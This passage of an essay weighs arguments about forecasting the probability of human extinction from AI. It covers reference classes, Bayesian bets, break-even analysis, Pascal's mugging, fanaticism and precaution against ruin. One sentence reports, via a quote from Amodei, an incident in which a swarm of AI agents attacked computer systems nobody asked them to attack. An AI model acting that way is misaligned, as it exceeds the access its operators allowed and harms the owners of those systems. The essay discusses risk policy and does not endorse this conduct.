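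Both counts are weak evidence. A species can disappear by gradually evolving into its successor, without being exterminated. The list of inventions could not include one that had killed everyone, because no one would be left to compile it. Alexander relies on neither count. He wants a reason to prefer one reference class to another, and finds none in Cowen's essay.

Cowen could also mean that the future could go in a hundred different ways and extinction is only one of them, so its chance is about 1 per cent. This reading is fair, since he writes that extinction is a distant possibility like every other future. But the method gives absurd results for the starship. The aliens might want to study humanity, buy uranium, convert people to their religion or colonise Venus, or they might have died long ago. Anyone can make the chance of an attack as low as they like by inventing more peaceful stories.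 The method fails because the stories differ in how specific and how probable they are.

The last candidate is a rule that any unproven claim counts as having no chance of being true. Alexander compares it with the early weeks of Covid. By his account, doctors found no study of whether the new virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did, though they also had no evidence that it didn't.

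These replies refute anyone who infers safety from ignorance, but the starship is a less convincing analogy for AI. A craft that has crossed interstellar space must have builders far more advanced than humans, so the astronomers would already know something alarming about it. The two sides dispute whether AI will ever become a comparable power with aims of its own. People also build AI themselves and can examine it at each stage, which they could not do with the starship.

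### Fifty per cent

Alexander argues that someone who knows nothing about whether a statement is true should give it a probability of 50 per cent. His example is "bloxors are greeblic", as judged by a reader who has never seen either word. Anyone who gives a different figure is claiming to know something and should say what it is.

The rule gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose a person who knows nothing at all about AI considers the statement that it will kill everyone by 2100. The rule gives 50 per cent. It gives the same figure to the statement that AI will kill everyone before 2060, and to the statement that it will do so between 2060 and 2100. But those two periods make up the whole, so

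$$P(\text{by 2100})=P(\text{before 2060})+P(\text{2060 to 2100})=0.5+0.5=1.$$

The same person now holds both that extinction has a 50% chance and that it is certain. Alexander himself criticizes counting stories about the starship because it assumes that the stories deserve equal weight, but splitting the question into "yes" and "no" makes the same assumption about the two answers.

Alexander can reply that the rule is meant for nonsense words, where there is no obvious way to divide the possibilities more finely, and that he does not apply it to AI. In the same post he puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, after much thought. His main demand, that anyone who is confident the risk is small must give reasons, also still stands. But anyone who says 33 per cent must give reasons too, and Alexander's reply does not explain how he reached that figure. According to Pinker, who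 is sceptical of such forecasts, Alexander's stated estimates range from one in five to one in three.

Alexander's summary is also not quite fair to Cowen, who expects AI to cause a great deal of disruption, much of it bad, and never wrote that everything would be fine. Cowen's case for going ahead relies on a further argument, which Alexander does not answer.

### No option of standing still

Cowen anticipated the question of whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that staying put was not safe either, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending whatever anyone did about AI. Since every choice led into radical uncertainty, he argued, society might as well get something in return, such as cheaper intelligence, help against other existential risks, and a somewhat longer period of American leadership. He saw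 nothing to gain from waiting for a "more Chinese" version of the technology, and no prospect of international agreement when governments could not revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

This is a better argument than any of Alexander's reconstructions because it compares the options that people actually have. It can hold even if extinction is likely, provided that slowing down would reduce the danger too little to justify the drawbacks.

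That comparison, however, requires an estimate of both sides. Suppose that building very powerful AI quickly carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that taking an extra decade carries 6 per cent. Cowen is right that the risk cannot be zero, but going slower would still reduce it by four percentage points. Someone who holds that nobody can foresee the effects of AI cannot know that this difference is small, or that a faster American programme would prolong American leadership. Strict agnosticism therefore undercuts Cowen's own case for speed. His best defence is that he thinks people can predict short-term matters, including how rival governments will behave over the next few years.

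Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, rejects the choice between stopping and plunging ahead. He recalls that in the Covid pandemic one loud camp wanted permanent lockdowns and another wanted no precautions, while a few well-placed people pushed to produce vaccines as fast as possible, with masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime. For AI he proposes a crash programme of research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Cowen is closer to this than his talk of a plunge suggests, since he supports alignment research and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He disagrees with people who want to hold AI back while the research goes on.

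Events since 2023 have partly supported him. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) writes that OpenAI found its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. So companies can slow down, but she writes that OpenAI then released Astra even though the testers said they could not tell whether it was safe. Every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers, so no firm wants to slow down first.

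International restraint is untried. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States, China and other major powers, which would spread the development of superintelligent AI over perhaps a decade. Cowen (2026) still maintained in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* that America's enemies would not slow down. He also thought the American lead was worth having. He called the Western character of the smartest AI systems arguably the biggest soft-power win in human history in *AI With a Western Soul*, an interview with Sullivan and Finer (2026).

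An Irish Times columnist who is just as unsure about the dangers reached the opposite conclusion. *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) supports a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for slower progress, on the grounds that caution is rational when risks are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain". The columnist admits that slowing down will be hard practically and politically. He and Cowen start from much the same ignorance, so it cannot explain why they disagree. They differ over whether anyone can slow the race and what would be lost by trying.

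### Cowen as a forecaster

Cowen has made many predictions about AI since 2023. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) predicted unprecedented flourishing together with a crisis over what it means to be a person. In a keynote featured on the blog New Savanna, in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits think it will* (2026), Cowen expects AI to raise economic growth from about 2 to about 2.5 per cent a year and to change jobs radically without mass unemployment. In *The AI arms race*, a March 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI systems becomes "the bad guy itself".

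Cowen always allowed for short-term predictions, and his growth forecast may be one. His ranking of the risks is harder to reconcile with agnosticism, because nobody can rank misuse by governments above the danger from AI companies without assessing both, at least roughly. Even in 2023, when he called extinction a distant possibility, he was estimating its likelihood. Cowen fully accepts the step from complexity to unpredictable outcomes. He accepts the next step, that nobody can assess the risk, for human extinction but not for dangers he finds easier to imagine. He reaches the last step, that costly restraint is unwarranted, mainly by claiming that standing still is impossible.

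Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, also shares an episode summary in which he says that people worried about AI risk need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom and empower the state. By 2026 he wanted them to name investments that would pay off if they were right. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replied that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and had paid off well. The test works poorly for extinction, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. Someone who expects AI to become enormously capable before it becomes deadly also has good reason to own AI shares in the meantime.

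### Three routes to a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about governments that act on a probability of extinction by AI and have to defend it to the public. They do not argue from the history of inventions, and they agree with Alexander that people can in principle give a probability to an event that has never happened. They do not object to scholars who forecast extinction, or to companies that use the forecasts. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by appeal to his own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that all three fail for extinction by AI.

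Induction means counting past cases, as insurers do. A car insurer's estimate may shift by 20 per cent or so depending on which drivers it counts, which is tolerable. Political events are harder to match with past cases. A Greek exit from the euro in 2015 would have been the first of its kind, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI system or lose control of it, which is mainly what a forecaster needs to know. They concede, much as Knight did, that uniqueness is a matter of degree.

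Deduction, or calculating from a reliable theory, works for asteroids when combined with counting. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests around the world. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the unknowns are technical progress and human institutions. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. That assumption is shaky, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

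The remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork unless one of the other two supports it. These estimates vary enormously. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, in a post that Smith (2026) quotes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. A good track record does not settle whom to believe. If a forecaster who was excellent at predicting elections said that aliens would land within a year, people would not start preparing for them. A tendency to overestimate very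 rare events also hardly shows up in a track record.

The three routes are a fair test of a single headline number, but less fair to an estimate that combines several kinds of weak evidence, as climate scientists did when they narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. A forecaster can break extinction by AI into stages and look for evidence on each: whether developers will build much more capable systems, whether those systems will act against instructions, and whether people could contain them. Some of that evidence has appeared since 2024. The Irish Times quotes Amodei on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs on this subject now looks dated. But no record connects an incident like this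 with the death of everyone, so estimates of that last stage still depend on judgement.

### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the guesses tend to be too high. Many people go into AI research because they believe that AI will change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. Among people who work on AI safety, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. Many forecasters belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement whose members often prioritise existential risks. One popular scoring rule also gives forecasters an unlimited penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, but only a tiny penalty for overestimating the chance of a rare event. A forecaster who is unsure between a low figure and a high one therefore has a reason to report the high one.

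All of this is plausible, but forecasters might also underestimate the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note. They find the reasons for this less persuasive and leave them out, but at least two are worth considering. Researchers at AI companies have careers, and often shares, that depend on the technology going well. Alexander also points out that most people have underestimated how fast AI would advance since 2017, which is a closely related question.

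We can know that a bias exists without knowing how large it is. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. If that figure were ten times too high, the chance would be 0.3 per cent, which is still a high risk of everyone dying.

### What a state owes the people it restricts

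The essay's political argument does not depend on any particular bias. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who relies on a forecaster's number must be able to explain it, which requires the forecaster to have explained it first. The duty to explain is stronger when a policy is burdensome and the burden falls much more heavily on some people than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. The ban would hurt many people and firms, and the government would have to tell them that a speculative future danger made it necessary.

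Estimates of extinction risk matter because governments might base policy on them. In a population of 8 billion, a 1 per cent risk of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 0.01 per cent risk means 800,000. An official who accepted the 1 per cent estimate without question could use it to justify almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no method supports either estimate.

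Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose measures that fit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They argue that governments should also respond faster to new evidence, and can use forecasts of nearer, more measurable things, such as job losses or military spending on AI. They therefore accept the third step of the complexity argument in a limited form, that nobody can yet estimate the probability of extinction well enough to guide public policy. They accept the fourth step only for measures that restrict development, and allow that better evidence could change that.

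### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting website Metaculus, answered this argument in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She accepts that extinction by AI has no clear reference class but denies that this makes probabilities useless. She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers use words like "negligible", which readers interpret very differently.

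In her example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. He sees a 1 per cent chance that a cyberattack carried out with AI will shut down the American power grid for a day, and he would raise his estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand if that happened. A worried person puts the extinction risk at 10 per cent and the chance of the attack at 80 per cent, and would raise the first figure only to 10.2 per cent after an attack. The numbers show where the two disagree and which event would bring them closer together.

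The sceptic's numbers contradict each other. A 1 per cent chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times his original estimate. The mistake helps Hickman's case, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had called the risk negligible before the attack and worrying after it. Numbers can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. They would reserve the word "optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

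Hickman's best evidence is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, when *Foreign Policy* was telling its readers that Moscow probably would not attack, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34 per cent. They had reached 45 per cent by 28 January and jumped to 70 on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This supports the case for forecasting, but it is one success picked out afterwards, and Narayanan and Kapoor already grant that forecasters have shown skill in geopolitics. Nobody will ever be able to check a forecast of extinction the way they could check this one, which was settled within weeks.

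Her argument is stronger on conditional questions. Nuclear war has almost no precedents either, yet an analyst can usefully ask how much the danger would rise if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea. She argues that much of the value of such exercises for policymakers comes from identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe, and that the exact spread of people's estimates matters less.

In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Malcolm Sharpe observed that an official needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom does not show. Analysts can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, or from climate change if nobody cuts emissions for the climate's sake. It is unclear what a world without precautions would look like for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable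 partly to satisfy customers who want products that work. Sharpe thought this made probabilities of doom useless. A less drastic conclusion is that forecasters should estimate the risk with and without a given policy, which is harder than naming one number but closer to what governments have to decide.

### Which side has to prove its case

Hickman also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own. They write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. She asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. Aryeh Englander made a similar objection in a comment on the essay, arguing that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make matters worse. He also argued that a policy that helps if the risk is negligible ought to help if the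 risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their defence that the burden of evidence is unequal. People who want governments to restrict freedom justify it with high estimates of risk, so they have to defend those estimates, including against the charge of upward bias. Low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictive laws. This explains why the essay deals with only one kind of error, but it does not support the claim that restrictions would increase the danger, which is a forecast and needs evidence like any other. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argues that AI will be transformative but ordinary, more like electricity or the internet than a separate, superintelligent species. That view needs to be argued for, and critics can test it against what AI systems do.

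Governments do not always put the burden on those who want restrictions. In many countries, a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The Irish Times similarly compares AI to banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy, all of which can do huge damage and are regulated by governments. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that regulators of medicines have trials and past cases to work from. Even so, the principle they appeal to can also be used to argue for restrictions. Although a ban on open AI models takes something from developers who may never harm anyone, the absence of a ban exposes everyone else to a risk they did not choose and may reasonably refuse. Better forecasts would not settle whether the state should have to justify the ban or its absence.

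## The case for assigning probabilities anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to make policy without relying on a probability of extinction. A Bayesian would reply that this is impossible, because any decision will reflect some view of the odds. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief. An engineer who gives a dam a 2 per cent chance of failing this year is reporting how strongly she expects it to fail, given what she knows. A record of similar dams would help her, but she can give a figure without one.

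### Two bets and a certain loss

Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, because people whose beliefs break the rules will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens.

Suppose an official gives a flood next year a probability of 40 per cent, and no flood a probability of 70 per cent. She should think $40 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a flood, and $70 a fair price for one that pays $100 if there isn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $110. Exactly one will pay $100, so she loses $10 whether or not there is a flood.

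A bettor can also be made to lose money if his probabilities add up to less than 100 per cent. Many of Ellsberg's players avoided the unknown urn whichever colour paid. If one of them treats red and black as 45 per cent each, he should be willing to sell a $100 ticket on each colour for $45. He takes in $90 and has to pay out $100. The bookmaker can't profit from either trick if the two probabilities add up to exactly 100 per cent.

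Ellsberg's player can reasonably reply that he never agreed to buy and sell at the same price. He might pay up to $45 for a ticket on red and refuse to sell one for less than $55, in which case no bookmaker can arrange bets that guarantee him a loss. In effect he holds a range of probabilities instead of a single number, as many advocates of robust policies recommend. The Dutch book argument therefore constrains people who have a precise degree of belief in each outcome, but does not prove that everybody must have one.

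The argument also puts little constraint on the people it does apply to, because coherence only rules out contradictions, like the one between the sceptic's figures in Hickman's example. A bookmaker can't guarantee a profit against someone who gives extinction from AI a 33 per cent chance and survival 67 per cent, or against someone who gives them 0.001 and 99.999 per cent.

### What a refusal implies

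People who are unsure of the odds of a flood can decline to bet on it, but a government with an ageing dam has to either repair it or leave it alone. Suppose a government would pay $10 billion to remove some threat completely, but would not pay $100 billion. If the disaster would cost $50 trillion, and the government cares only about expected cost, it is acting as if the probability were between 0.02 and 0.2 per cent. Its ministers may say that nobody can know the odds, but they have acted on a range, and others could criticise that range more easily if the ministers had stated it.

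This inference depends heavily on what we assume the government cares about. It might refuse the larger sum because it ignores deaths abroad, or because it thinks it has no right to impose such a burden on its citizens without better evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor would argue. A choice reflects both a probability and a set of values, so Bayesians favor stating the two separately to let critics tell whether they object to the forecast or to the values.

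### Breaking even

Often the decision-maker does not need a precise probability, only to know whether it lies above or below the point at which a measure pays for itself. Take a measure that costs $10 billion and reduces the chance of a $50 trillion loss, which is a little less than half of what the world economy produces in a year. It pays on average if the cut in probability, $\Delta p$, satisfies

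$$\Delta p>\frac{\$10\text{ billion}}{\$50\text{ trillion}}=0.0002,$$

or 0.02 percentage points. If the danger is 10 per cent, the measure has to remove only one part in 500 of it. If the danger is 1 per cent, it has to remove one part in 50. Even if the danger is 0.12 per cent, the figure that the sceptical group gave Rosenberg and colleagues for AI, the measure pays if it removes more than a sixth. People who disagree enormously about the danger could therefore agree to buy it.

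That makes break-even analysis a useful answer to people who say the odds are unknowable, but the hard part is then estimating how much the measure would lower the danger. The first three rows below show what happens if the measure works well, barely or hardly at all. In the other two, the official does not know whether it will lower the danger or raise it.

| Effect on the probability of disaster | Average cut (percentage points) | Value of the cut | Gain or loss after cost |
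|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 0.1 points | 0.1 | $50 billion | +$40 billion |
| Cuts it by 0.02 points | 0.02 | $10 billion | 0 |
| Cuts it by 0.001 points | 0.001 | $0.5 billion | −$9.5 billion |
| 80% chance of cutting it by 0.05 points, 20% chance of raising it by 0.05 | 0.03 | $15 billion | +$5 billion |
| 60% chance of cutting it by 0.05 points, 40% chance of raising it by 0.05 | 0.01 | $5 billion | −$5 billion |

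If the measure could help or harm by 0.05 points, the official must be more than 70 per cent confident that it helps. Doubts about whether a measure will help are common. A subsidy for biofuel, for example, can increase emissions if farmers clear forest to grow the crop. Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor have similar doubts about slowing or restricting AI.

Doubt about whether a measure would raise or lower the danger doesn't automatically favour doing nothing. An official who believes that restrictions probably raise the danger has a reason to lift those already in force. She may also have a reason to pay for research. In the last row of the table, she should not buy the measure without more information. But suppose she could learn from a study beforehand whether the measure would help. There is a 60 per cent chance she would find that it was worth $25 billion, or $15 billion after the cost of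 the measure. Otherwise, she would keep her money. On average, the study would be worth up to $9 billion to her.

### Pascal's mugging

The break-even point falls as the stakes rise. If the loss were a thousand times larger, the $10 billion measure would pay for itself by cutting the probability by one in 5 million, and a large enough loss could make up for any probability, however small. This is the main problem within the Bayesian position, at least for people who weigh probabilities and stakes by expected value.

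The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The number is far larger than a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) with 7.6 trillion layers, yet it takes only a few symbols to write down. A standard way of assigning probabilities to strange hypotheses penalises them according to the length of their shortest full description. Adding a few symbols lowers the probability a little but can increase the number of victims beyond comprehension, so the penalty is too small to offset the increase. Yudkowsky worried that an AI system that reasoned this way would let such threats override everything else. He had no solution, but would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than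 pay.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the puzzle into a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers and would use them to keep any promise. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for it. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

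In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal at first has a good reason to refuse the mugger. He allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger would bring back ten times the money, but a much lower chance of 2,000 times, because the man probably doesn't have that much. The probability falls faster than the promised reward grows. This defence fails once Pascal names a single probability that the mugger could deliver any reward, however large, because the mugger can then promise enough to make handing over the money worthwhile in expectation.

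A common reply is that opposite stories are equally likely. The mugger might reward people who refuse him, or a stranger with real powers might turn up tomorrow and want the same money. If such possibilities balance, Pascal can ignore them all and keep his wallet. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and pointed out that they would have to balance exactly, since any difference would be multiplied by the same vast number. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. That is sensible advice for anyone who calculates that he should give his wallet to an unarmed mugger, but it doesn't identify the mistake.

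### The devil's tickets

A better rule than expected value might let people turn down a tiny chance of an enormous benefit in favour of a smaller, certain one. Philosophers call the opposing view fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite benefit is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain, or fund research with a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Fanaticism favours the research. Wilkinson finds this deeply counterintuitive, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

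The central argument does not rely on expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. After 50,000 exchanges the ticket is good for $10^{50{,}000}$ years, but the chance that it works is below one in $10^{21}$, and the person dies that night. The reasoning has four steps:

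1. Begin with something good that is certain.
2. A vastly larger benefit is better, even if it is very slightly less likely.
3. Repeat the exchange until the probability is as small as you like.
4. If every ticket is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept the last ticket, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The second, timidity, is to turn down one of the exchanges, which means holding that no increase in the benefit, however large, could justify some slight drop in its probability. The third is to deny step four and say that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

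A ceiling on value is the natural justification for timidity, which sounds like common sense, but it also distorts ordinary choices. If ten billion happy years are already close to the best possible outcome, more years can add little value. Suppose a coin toss gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second bet on the same toss offers $10^{80}$ happy years on heads and one extra second of misery on tails. Someone who thinks ten billion happy years are close enough to the ceiling would reject the second bet to avoid the extra second of misery.

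A ceiling also makes today's decisions depend on the distant past. If history has already brought the world close to the maximum, saving people now adds almost nothing, so a donor would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson extends this objection to every view that rejects fanaticism. In his example, the donor is uncertain in a particular way about how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. The long shot can then be at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels, so she has to prefer it. Yet she knows that if she studied the Indus Valley, she would stop preferring the long shot whatever she found.

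These are strong objections to timidity, but they don't establish fanaticism. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) found that the general principles behind both arguments from distant places and times are inconsistent with fanaticism too. Only restricted versions of those principles support it.

Recklessness also has odd results. A gamble might have a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on without end. Each prize adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. Judged by expected value, the gamble is better than any prize it can pay, so a winner would always give up the prize to play again. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory has to accept a result of this kind or give up an even more plausible principle. They add that a reckless person must prefer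 any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. Avoiding lung cancer would then be a minor reason not to smoke, compared with the chance of living until someone discovers how to make life infinitely good.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney recommends a middle position that allows people to have no settled preference between the long shot and the safe option. This avoids some of the strange verdicts but gives less guidance to a person who must choose.

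### Ignoring small chances

A simpler response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a letter of 1714, and the naturalist Buffon later suggested a threshold of one in 10,000. Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that a person lives only once and makes too few gambles for wins and losses to average out, so someone who takes a one-in-a-quadrillion bet will almost certainly never win it. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force for selfish choices but finds it weaker for moral ones, because many people make decisions that affect the world, and their long shots can average out even if no single person's do.

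The effect of ignoring risks below a fixed probability also depends on how finely people describe outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas observe that even a 50 per cent chance of ten happy years consists of countless slightly different lives, each with a probability below the threshold. To avoid ignoring everything, people have to group risks into classes and decide how broad each class should be. A regulator who ignores a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of failure at each of 10,000 dams is ignoring a nearly 10 per cent chance that at least one will fail that year.

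Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the most extreme results of a gamble, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. This solves the problem of description but keeps a sharp threshold. A chance of creating $10^{80}$ good lives that falls a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating one life just above it.

Petra Kosonen's *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* argues that people who ignore small chances are open to exploitation. Suppose a gambler ignores any chance below 1 per cent. She will get a prize only if a wheel stops on green, which has a 40 per cent chance. The prize is a ticket with a 2 per cent chance of $10,000, so her overall chance of the money is 0.8 per cent, and she ignores it. She therefore pays a dollar to change the prize to a sure $10. If the wheel stops on green, the ticket's 2 per cent chance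 is above her threshold, so she pays another dollar to change back. She then has her original ticket and two dollars less. If the wheel stops elsewhere, she has lost a dollar for nothing. She could protect herself by foreseeing the second exchange and refusing the first, but then she is no longer deciding by her rule alone.

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugger but does not defeat the case for giving priority to the distant future. One reason is that published estimates of extinction risk are far above any reasonable threshold for discounting.

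### Percentages and their critics

A 3 per cent chance of catastrophe is far too high to count as Pascal's mugging in Bostrom's sense. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging, people misapply the term to anything with high stakes, whatever its probability. Even the sceptical group's figure for AI is about one in 800, which Buffon would not have treated as negligible. For the climate, the IPCC's "very likely" range for sensitivity is 2 to 5°C, which leaves up to a 10 per cent chance of a value outside it. Small percentages also deserve more attention than most people give them. Wilkinson cites a study in which many people rated an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk.

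The chance of a disaster is different from the chance that one person's action prevents it. If the danger from AI is 5 per cent and a $2,000 donation removes a billionth of it, the donation has a one-in-20-billion chance of preventing the disaster. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, that saves 0.4 lives on average, fewer than the one life in Wilkinson's bednet example. The donation looks better than bednets only if the donor also counts the vast number of people who might live later, and the argument then starts to resemble the mugger's. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a mugging on similarly plausible facts about the long-term future, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint. The Forum's entry compares work on existential risk to voting, which can be worthwhile despite the tiny chance of deciding the result. The problem hardly arises for a government that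 can remove a fiftieth of a 1 per cent danger, because its chance of preventing the disaster is one in 5,000. It may return for climate policy if damages have a fat enough tail, a case the economist Martin Weitzman studied.

Sceptics answer that the percentages are unsupported. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a post on the blog From the New World, criticises the habit of giving any unprecedented disaster at least a 1 per cent chance because smaller ones have happened. It argues that probabilities in large systems often lie very close to zero or one. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. The post also argues that every scientific and industrial revolution so far has run into diminishing returns long before producing anything like superintelligence.

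The objection to an automatic 1 per cent is fair, since a number that people choose because it sounds modest is not evidence. But the coin example supports the sceptic only because everyone knows the coins are fair and independent. If someone draws 40 balls from Ellsberg's unknown urn, putting each one back, and every mix of colours is equally likely, the chance that all 40 are red is about 3 per cent. Similarly, if the true chance of disaster is either almost zero or almost one, a person who is 97 per cent sure that it is almost zero should still put the chance of disaster at about 3 per cent. The post rejects a version of this reply from the AI researcher Neel Nanda, arguing that historical patterns count as evidence and that anyone who wants to set them aside must offer evidence against them. That is reasonable, but the two sides dispute how far a pattern from steam engines and electricity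 applies to AI.

One reader commented that he reaches his low percentage by adding up his estimates for several dangers, such as a system trained towards the wrong goal or a person who deliberately builds a destructive one. He wondered whether he had good reasons for each figure or was merely reluctant to write zero. Anyone who offers a small percentage should ask the same question.

A sceptic who rejects the $10 billion measure because the disaster is too unlikely must also hold that its probability is at most one in 5,000, since no measure can remove more risk than exists. That is a confident claim about a system she may call unpredictable. A safer objection is that nobody has shown the measure would reduce the risk. She can make that objection without estimating how large the risk is.

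## The case for precaution against ruin

Some people distrust every published probability of catastrophe and conclude from this that society should be more careful. They argue that if nobody understands a system well enough to foresee how it might fail, nobody should expose it to irreparable damage. They share Cowen's view that people can predict little, but not his conclusion that society should go ahead anyway.

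The best-known statement of this view is *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and his colleagues hold that when people suspect an action of risking severe harm to the public worldwide, its promoters must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They treat this rule as decisive only for ruin, meaning a loss from which recovery is impossible, such as the extinction of a species. For smaller, local losses, they recommend the usual weighing of costs against benefits. They also argue that anyone who distrusts climate models should want stricter climate policy, because the models may underestimate the danger.

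### Small risks, taken repeatedly

A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses all of it has to stop playing, however good his odds were. If each round carries an independent chance $p$ of ruin, his chance of ruin over $n$ rounds is

$$P(\text{ruin})=1-(1-p)^n.$$

A 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, taken 1,000 times, gives $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent.

| Chance of ruin each time | Taken 100 times | Taken 1,000 times | Taken 10,000 times |
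|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

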